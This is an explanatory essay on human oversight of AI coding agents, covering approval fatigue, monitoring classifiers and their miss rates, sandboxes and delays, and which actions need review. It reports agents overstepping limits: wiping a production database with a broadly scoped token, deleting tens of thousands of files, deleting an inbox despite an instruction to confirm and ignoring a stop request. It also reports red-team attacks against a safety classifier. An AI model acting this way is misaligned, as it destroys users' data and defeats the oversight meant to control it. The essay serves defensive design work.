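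The rise from 93% to 97% also does not prove that users are paying less attention. Better models could have proposed fewer unwanted actions, and users who disliked the prompts could have turned them off, which would have removed those users from the figures.

In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, so they are evidently willing to disagree with it. But a plan is written in ordinary language and contains many things to disagree with, including matters of taste, while a single command may be obviously necessary. The gap between 39% and 3% probably reflects both closer reading and more real objections.

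The settings people choose are better evidence because they record a decision to stop checking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off.

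Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. If someone clicks "don't ask again" on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, the setting still applies the next morning, when they are rested. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that the user had set to run without approval, and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information to judge. These reports show that the habit occurs outside laboratory tests, but they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the counts can't be used to estimate how risky either situation is.

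### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

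This evidence is more realistic than the experiment, but it is observational. Users chose which kind of checking to use, and Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they followed that advice, manual sessions included more work that could cause serious harm, which could produce a gap even if both checks were equally good. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged many sessions in which the classifier had already stopped a harmful action, those sessions would lower the figure for automatic checking. The data is consistent with manual approval being less safe, but it doesn't establish how much less safe, or that manual approval caused the difference.

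### Why smaller experiments found better reviewers

Two experiments from outside the large AI companies found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did. The figures below are for people who answered an ordinary prompt about each action.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Actions they should have refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
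| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People caught a larger share of bad actions in the experiments where bad actions were more common, as research on rare targets would predict. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and definitions of a bad action. Yan's "overreach" ranged from telephoning an airport to confirm a flight, which only 12% of these reviewers refused, to announcing publicly that the user was travelling, which 79% refused. Some people may have reasonably approved an extra action because they found it helpful.

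Still, designers should be wary of catch rates from tests full of bad actions. A reviewer who stops half of the unsafe requests when every second request is unsafe will probably stop a smaller share in ordinary work, where they are rarer. Even with frequent threats, players of the browser game missed about one in three across 40,000 plays, although that informal result also reflects prompts that lacked the context needed to judge them.

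Hossain and colleagues tested whether missing context was the problem. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the approval screen. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third also added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth used the same facts as the log to state what the action would do, such as send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

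Reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests with the simplest screen, 32.5% with the full log and 24.2% with the assembled statement. Refusals of safe requests also rose, from 8% to 14%, but not enough to explain the drop in unsafe approvals. Applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled results gives a sensitivity of about 1.3 for the simplest screen and 1.8 for the assembled statement, while the criterion falls from about 0.75 to 0.2. The extra information seems to have helped people recognise unsafe requests and also made them readier to refuse. The difference between the assembled statement and the full log was small enough that it could be due to chance.

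So part of what looks like habit is a lack of information. But the median decision took 33 seconds with the assembled statement, compared with 16 seconds with the simplest screen, and reviewers rated the work as considerably more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of a developer's day. Better prompts may therefore help people judge an agent's actions but also add to the pressure to stop doing so.

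### Careful people and long experience

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that even careful developers approve some of their agents' actions without close review. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70% versus 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained both the knowledge and the approvals.

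These results are self-reported, and a developer needed to approve only one of seven types of action too readily to be counted. A developer may sensibly approve web searches without checking them closely and still read every deletion. The more worrying result is that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not make up for it with other safeguards.

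The best evidence of how oversight changes over months comes from people reviewing agents' work after it is done. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The data covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last.

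Better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not directly measure code quality, and the developers of all four main agents updated them during the period. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most, but reviewers who found nothing wrong would also have commented less. Stronger evidence is that a reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval and the calendar date did not. The date should have mattered if updates to the agents were the whole explanation. Reviewers could still have learned, correctly, which kinds of agent code needed less scrutiny. They also began to approve agents' code more readily than code by people in the same projects, which could reflect either misplaced or well-founded trust.

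### Whether oversight erodes the skills it needs

A reviewer who has stopped reading could in principle start again, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that this becomes harder with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge argued that people who only watch automation lose the skill and understanding they need to correct it. Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents in their position paper, and add that people may also lose critical judgement. They warn that someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never develop the necessary skills.

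In support, the paper cites research linking extended use of AI with lost skills, weaker critical thinking and poorer detection of abnormalities. It also describes a feedback loop that could worsen the problem. Developers train models partly on human feedback and often judge agents by signals such as whether users approve of the result. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which would encourage the next reviewer to skim. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from known training methods and don't claim that anyone has observed the full loop.

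Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user must follow a multi-step plan as it runs. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these are necessary but argue that using them takes the attention and judgement that long use of AI weakens. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives each side some support. Better evidence on the screen sharply reduced unsafe approvals without any training, but reviewers had to work harder.

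The claim about lost skills goes further than its evidence. Much of the research concerns people who used AI to write, learn or make decisions, not people who spent months supervising agents. It shows that delegating a task can weaken the ability to do it, which is a good reason to expect weaker oversight, but it doesn't measure oversight directly. The drop in Anthropic's experiment isn't evidence of lost skill either, because 50 prompts are too few for someone to lose a professional skill. Testing the same reviewers after a rest, and again after several months, would help to separate lost skill from reduced attention, because a rest should restore attention but not a skill that has faded through disuse.

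### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's usage data gives more reason for hope about what happens as people gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic analysis that The Greek Courier reposted, shows that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), while more experienced users interrupt it in about 9%. But experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals more often, in over 40% of sessions after roughly 750 sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

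On this view, people's attention shifts with experience rather than disappearing, which counts against the claim that experience simply makes them passive. But the figures leave some room for doubt. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have answered prompts only because they had not yet found the setting to change this. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. If their turns contain more actions, a higher rate of interruption per turn could mean the same or a lower rate per action.

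In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers interrupted the agent because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may be supervising the quality of the work closely while paying little attention to its dangers. They can also miss quality problems. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output but still missed hidden defects.

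Someone who turns off approval prompts and watches the agent instead must, like the Uber operator, notice a harmful action without being alerted and stop it before it takes effect. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

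## Deciding what must be stopped without waiting for a person

Someone who watches an agent and intends to interrupt it needs enough time to do so. A designer can check this before assigning anyone to the job, by comparing how quickly the harm would happen with how quickly a person could prevent it. Human backup can work only if:

- time left before harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time the stop takes

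The time available for a person to intervene starts when they could first see the problem, which may be later than when a sensor detects it. It ends when nobody can prevent or undo the harm. If that is too little time for an attentive person to intervene, the action needs an automatic safeguard, a mechanism that blocks, limits or reverses an action without waiting for a person. Having enough time doesn't guarantee safety, since it means only that an attentive person could intervene.

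### The time test in Tempe

The Uber operator had enough time to respond only if she watched the road instead of waiting for the computer. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had two to four seconds to start responding, after allowing for the time the car needed to stop. In Merat and Jamson's simulator study, drivers took 0.9 seconds to respond, well within that limit, but supervisors took 2.4 seconds, which would leave little or nothing to spare.

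The computer's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a quarter of the driver's response time. Even if the alert had come 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software recognised the emergency, a person could have slowed the car but not stopped it, because the car was by then about its stopping distance from Herzberg.

### A deletion that finishes before anyone can read the log

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from a database. The agent runs a faulty command that permanently deletes 40,000 genuine records in two seconds. A reviewer is watching the log closely, and a line describing the command appears as the deletion starts.

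| What has to happen | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The reviewer notices the new line | 2 |
| The reviewer reads and understands it | 4 |
| The reviewer decides that it is wrong | 2 |
| The reviewer presses the stop key | 1 |
| The database halts the command | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

The reviewer needs ten seconds to stop the deletion but has only two. A clearer log or a more alert reviewer might save a few seconds, but just reading the log line takes longer than the deletion. The designer therefore has to delay the harm, for example by holding the command until someone approves it, deleting the records slowly in batches, or keeping deleted records recoverable for two days.

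Real agents have deleted data almost as fast. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a deletion that took nine seconds. *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a reviewer who needed ten seconds to stop the agent would have lost about 4,800 files and saved the other 90%. A slow response can still limit harm that builds up gradually, although the files deleted first may be the important ones.

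### How Uber's software held back from braking

The Tempe car had two automatic safeguards that might have compensated for the operator's inattention. Uber had restricted the emergency braking in its own software and switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Uber had different reasons for these two decisions, and they needed different remedies, though press reports often treated them as one decision.

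Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which it did not brake while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. This also gave the operator a chance to take over. The NTSB found that the system did not alert the operator at the start of that second, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that it did.

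If the danger remained after one second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

These rules allowed hard braking in very few situations, because the same limits defined an emergency and capped the response to it. If avoiding a crash already required more braking than the limits permitted, it would normally require even more after another second at speed. The software could then brake hard only if the danger had eased during that second, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back.

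Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because the software sometimes identified hazards that did not exist and, without the pause, would have made extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. Needless hard braking is dangerous in traffic. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say that sudden braking caused these collisions. The investigators accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with the rule against braking to soften a crash. False alarms are also a weaker reason for that rule than for the pause, because a hazard still detected after a second of checking is more likely to be real.

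The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how these choices affected the impact speed. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before the original time of impact, within its own limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39 mph. The reduction is small because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have slowed to the low 20s. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* reports an engineer's similar estimate of 24 mph, assuming 1.3 seconds of braking. The limit on how quickly braking could build up therefore mattered at least as much as the one-second pause.

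### Why Volvo's braking was off

The Volvo XC90 came with a system, marketed as City Safety, that warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The system worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's computer took over.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for disabling Volvo's system. Their radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals from the other. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. Fortune, reporting on the preliminary findings, instead wrote that Uber disabled Volvo's system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which had been Uber's reason for limiting emergency braking by its own software. The difference matters because better detection or a different threshold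 can reduce false alarms but would not stop two radars from interfering with each other.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

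The warning alone might have helped. It would have come when the car was about 164 feet away, leaving an attentive person roughly a second and a half to respond and still stop. That is enough for a driver who responds in 0.9 seconds but not for a supervisor who takes 2.4 seconds. The automatic braking did not depend on a person responding.

Volvo's result is probably optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety could also respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, give Volvo's result some independent support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed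 considerably before hitting it.

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it left City Safety on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Uber had also removed action suppression and allowed its software to brake hard to soften a crash. These changes took nine months, so the incompatibility was a problem engineers could solve.

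Uber reported no increase in false alarms after the changes. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result does not show how the software would have performed at the old limit of 45 mph. The lower speed was also a safeguard, because a car at 25 mph needs about a third of the stopping distance of a car at 44 mph, which gives both the software and the person more time.

### Automatic safeguards for agents

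Designers of AI agents can choose from several kinds of automatic safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Use of files, accounts or commands outside the task | Someone must work out what each task needs, and the agent gets stuck if it needs more |
| Sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent runs | Changes and connections outside that area | Someone must configure access for new tools, and data inside remains exposed |
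| Spending or deletion limit | A single large loss | Large legitimate jobs need an exception, and small losses can add up |
| Delay or undo | Permanent loss of data | Storage and slower clean-up, with no remedy for leaked information |
| Classifier | Actions that a model judges harmful or unauthorised | Computing time, false alarms and misses |
| Absolute refusal | A whole category of actions, even if the user requests one | People must carry out legitimate actions of that kind themselves |

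Permissions, sandboxes, limits and delays apply whether or not an action looks dangerous, so a misleading command does not bypass them. For the same reason, they treat useful and harmful deletions within the permitted area alike.

The nine-second deletion happened because the agent's access was too broad and nothing delayed its command. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, describes the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the developer's computer. The token, a stored key that lets a program use an account, gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but the agent sent its command through Railway's interface for programs, where deletions took effect immediately.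 Railway later recovered the data.

Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, so the time before permanent harm is now two days instead of seconds, which is ample if someone notices the deletion. The delay can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a support request by the user meirelon, a customer saw deleted data still listed, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it.

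Once an agent has sent a password or a customer list to someone else, the leak cannot be undone. A sandbox that blocks network connections can prevent such a leak. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code offers a sandbox that restricts file and network access for shell commands, and Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuration and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation.

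Anthropic's classifier is also meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. In an example Anthropic gives from its own work, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

### What classifiers trade away

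A classifier is more flexible than a fixed limit because it can compare an action with what the user requested. But as Uber found with emergency braking, reducing false alarms usually means missing more real dangers.

Anthropic's classifier first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking. A slower check then re-examines only the actions that the filter blocked. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. The slower check therefore saves about 810 interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also raises the share of overstepping actions that the classifier misses from 6.6% to 17%.

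The trade-off is easier to justify for an agent than for a car, because a wrongly blocked agent can usually try another approach, whereas needless hard braking can cause a crash. Anthropic also published both error rates, so customers can judge the choice. However, the miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Outside testers have since attacked later versions of the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions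 succeeded with the classifier on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with it off, so this test shows little about how much the classifier adds.

A check that reads only the command will miss some harms. For example, "make clean && make" normally removes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but a project can redefine "clean" so that it deletes the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox and records its effects. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

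The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including Anthropic's classifier. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others.

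The advantage is probably largest on the 102 tasks because the researchers built them around the weakness Caper addresses. They also ran each task only once. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it blocks outside connections. This rules out many useful tasks unless someone allows selected destinations. A trial run also shows only what a command does at the time, so the system needs other evidence to predict whether a program will cause harm later.

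### How people come to switch safeguards off

People have a reason to weaken any safeguard that interrupts harmless work. A developer who needs to run one script may permit all scripts because writing a narrow rule takes longer.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of them may have been working in a sandbox, so these choices were not necessarily careless. Abdelwahab similarly explains that narrower tokens existed in the Railway incident, but the company's setup process did not make clear which one to choose, and the easiest route produced a token with far more access than the work required.

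Designers can make protections harder to weaken. When a user turns on Anthropic's classifier, Claude Code sets aside earlier rules that would allow almost any command, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is incomplete. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that settings stored in a project folder cannot switch on automatic mode or the mode that skips checks. Someone who downloads another person's project therefore does not inherit that person's decision to reduce protection. Users can still choose either mode when they start the program.

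Fewer false alarms also make people less tempted to turn a safeguard off, and an imperfect safeguard that stays on can prevent more harm than a stricter one that people disable. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the classifier because its engineers were growing tired of prompts and moving towards turning off permission checks altogether.

Uber replaced Volvo's safety system with its own software, and the NTSB criticised it for not replacing the system's full capabilities. Uber's software had a longer view of the road and handled many more situations, but in some respects it was worse at emergency braking. A company that removes a sandbox or a deletion limit because it now has a classifier could make the same mistake. It should first list the harms that the old safeguard prevented and test whether the new one prevents them too.

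### How much a person adds to a classifier

A company might keep both a classifier and a human reviewer, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. Anthropic's study of paid testers, who each saw one dangerous command, has enough data to calculate how often this happened.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
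| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed.

It is tempting to calculate the joint result from the separate catch rates. The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%, and multiplying these gives a joint miss rate of 9.5%. The actual rate was 10.4%. Multiplication works only if the two checks miss things independently, so that a tester is just as likely to catch a command that the classifier missed as any other. The correct calculation is:

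- joint miss rate = classifier's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on the commands that the classifier missed

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands, not six. Six is a small number, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

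Assuming independence causes only a small error here, and only because the testers caught so little. Suppose a better reviewer catches 80% of all dangerous commands but only 30% of those that the classifier misses. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give an estimate that 2.2% of dangerous commands get past both checks, but the true figure would be 7.7%, more than three times as high.

Two checks tend to miss the same things when they rely on the same evidence. If a person and a classifier both read only "make clean && make", neither can tell from the text that it will delete the source code. A second reader adds little, but a trial run, a backup or a sandbox can still help. Similarly, Volvo's system would have been valuable in Tempe because it had its own sensors and software and did not depend on Uber's labels for Herzberg or the operator's attention.

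The calculation also assumes that the two checks do not affect each other. But a reviewer who knows that a classifier has already approved a command may look at it less carefully. The testers answered ordinary permission prompts, so the study does not measure this effect.

### What people may notice that classifiers miss

The 0.6 points in the tester study are weaker evidence against human review than they appear. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, the kind its classifier was built to recognise. People may matter more for harms that the classifier's designers did not anticipate, or that depend on facts the classifier does not have.

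Anthropic's account of the classifier's mistakes supports this reply. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier can mistake such a loose request, or earlier approval of a similar action, for consent. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no change that did more good than harm.

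The classifier is also designed to receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This makes it harder for the agent, or for instructions hidden in a file, to persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe. But if Claude tries to cancel a particular computing job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether Claude looked up the right job or guessed.

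The person who gave the instruction often knows these things, including what they meant by "tidy up", and may recognise that a job belongs to a colleague. A classifier cannot replace that knowledge just by getting better at recognising dangerous commands. It is uncertain whether people use the knowledge when a prompt appears, and a study set in an artificial project could not show this.

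## Choosing which actions a person must judge

A person who knows what "tidy up" meant can apply that knowledge only to the prompts they read. Mitchell and colleagues therefore advise designers to treat expert attention as a scarce resource, which means deciding where to use it.

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day and its reviewer spends eight seconds on each prompt, the average in Yan's experiment. Reviewing everything takes 40 minutes. If the agent asked about only 30 actions, the reviewer could spend 80 seconds on each in the same 40 minutes, enough to open a file or check a recipient. But the extra time doesn't help if the harmful actions are among the 270 that nobody sees, so the designer needs a good way to choose the 30.

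### Sorting actions into run, block and ask

The choice depends mainly on these properties of an action:

- **Reversibility:** whether someone can restore the earlier state, and how long they have to do it.
- **Reach:** which people and systems the action affects beyond the agent's own workspace.
- **Ambiguity:** whether people who know the task could reasonably disagree about whether the user authorised the action.

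The severity scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions combined reversibility and reach. It ran from 0, for a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Anthropic applied the scale after the fact, but a designer can ask the same questions in advance:

1. List the agent's possible actions by their effect and destination. The name of a command is not enough, because the same upload can be routine if it goes to a private store and a leak if it goes to a public one.
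2. Block actions that would do severe, permanent harm and that the task never requires.
3. Let an action run if someone can easily undo it and it affects only the agent's workspace.
4. Try to make the remaining actions safer. A backup, a delay or a narrower permission may make an action reversible, so that it can run without a prompt.
5. Ask about an action that is still risky only if a person is likely to know something that would settle the question.
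6. Estimate how many prompts a day this produces. If the reviewer cannot read them all properly, return to step 4.

The table applies the procedure to some invented examples.

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Ambiguity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file whose earlier versions are saved | Easy to undo | Agent's workspace | Low | Run |
| Send a password to an outside address | Permanent | Outside the company | Low | Block |
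| Delete old customer records | Permanent without a backup | All customers | High, because "old" is vague | Add a backup, then ask |
| Send an auditor a report built from invoices | Permanent | Outside the company | High, because it depends on what the user allowed | Ask |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software check the block rules first and the run rules second, then send everything else to a person. In this order, a broad permission cannot override a prohibition, and a person judges any action that nobody foresaw. According to the paper, coarse categories stop safe actions, while very fine ones are burdensome to maintain.

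Some systems let an AI model decide which actions need a person's approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes one in which the model must require approval for any action that is irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful, and whenever it is unsure. Sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, while typing an ordinary search query does not. This rule is cautious about each action but does not limit the number of approval requests, so an agent that fills in forms all day would produce them all day.

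Leaving the sorting to individual users has not worked well either. Yan asked 35 people to write a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who saw a prompt for every action. Choosing "ask" let people put off the decision, and they usually said yes when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked.

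Wu and colleagues found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more from person to person than from one activity to another, so they recommend that teams agree on the rules together. A team can also make these decisions before a task starts, when nobody is waiting for the agent to finish.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

An obvious objection to all this sorting is that a prompt can only help, so a cautious designer should ask about everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how extra prompts could do harm. The reviewer in the model is perfectly reliable up to a capacity C and then gets worse with each further review. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far, the probability of catching a dangerous action is:

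- r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

When C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review, reaching 0.5 at the fiftieth and 0.2 at the sixty-fifth, where it stays.

Software gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person for approval. A dangerous action can get through if it scores below the threshold and runs without review, or if a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous actions run without review, but it tires the reviewer sooner.

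Suppose the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 0.5 and ten dangerous actions are still to come before it reaches the floor. One more review lowers the chance of catching each of the ten by 0.02, for an expected loss of 0.2 catches. The extra review gains 0.5 catches if the added action is dangerous and none if it is harmless, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 40%. Escalating every action means reviewing even those least likely to be dangerous, which makes the reviewer less likely to catch the dangerous ones.

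Turan reports the following results for three capacities. "Harm let through" is the share of dangerous actions that nobody stopped.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Harm let through at that share | Harm let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation on 125 actions, and no person reviewed them under these conditions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The actions were also deliberately difficult. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, so the best share of 64% can't be generalized to an ordinary agent whose actions are nearly all harmless.

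The paper's reviewers were AI personas told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. These results suggest that a model's instructions can strongly affect how it sorts actions, but they don't measure how much people disagree.

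The simulation assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Using the measured rates gives a lower estimate of the benefit of reducing the number of prompts.

### A worked example with 300 actions a day

Take an invented company whose agent performs 300 actions a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. In a working year of 250 days, that makes 75 harmful actions. Assume the reviewer catches 17% of those among the first 50 prompts each day and 5% after that, the rates in Anthropic's study of paid testers. The company can ask about everything, or sort the actions so that it asks about only 30 a day, which include 90% of the harmful ones. The shares of harmful actions caught are:

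- asking about all 300: (50 × 17% + 250 × 5%) ÷ 300 = 7%
- asking about 30: 90% × 17% = 15.3%

| | Ask about all 300 | Ask about 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a year | 75,000 | 7,500 |
| Harmful actions caught, of 75 | About 5 | About 11 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | About 70 | About 64 |

The reviewer catches about twice as many harmful actions with a tenth of the prompts. The calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally likely at any time of day, that the catch rate drops in a single step after 50 prompts and recovers overnight, and that reviewers doing real work respond as testers did to one clearly dangerous command. It also assumes that no other check stops the harmful actions first.

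The 90% figure is invented, but the 30 prompts would match asking about everything even if they contained only 41% of the harmful actions. The conclusion does depend on the reviewer getting worse during the day, and Anthropic's evidence for that is limited. If the catch rate stayed at 17%, asking about everything would catch 17% of the harmful actions, slightly more than the 15.3% from asking about 30.

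Yan's experiment gives another reason for caution, because removing harmless prompts did not make people noticeably stricter about the rest. In one version, an AI model chose which of the 18 actions needed a prompt. It let eight harmless ones run and prompted people about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This raised the share of overreaching actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% when they saw every action. However, eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the sorting had little fatigue to relieve.

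In the invented company, more than 99 in 100 prompts would still be harmless after sorting. The reviewer would see a harmful one about every four days, and rare problems are easy to miss even when someone is looking for them. Showing fewer prompts helps but is not enough. If better prompts raised the catch rate from 17% to 50%, the reviewer would catch 45% of the harmful actions with the same 30 prompts.

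### Alarm fatigue in other fields

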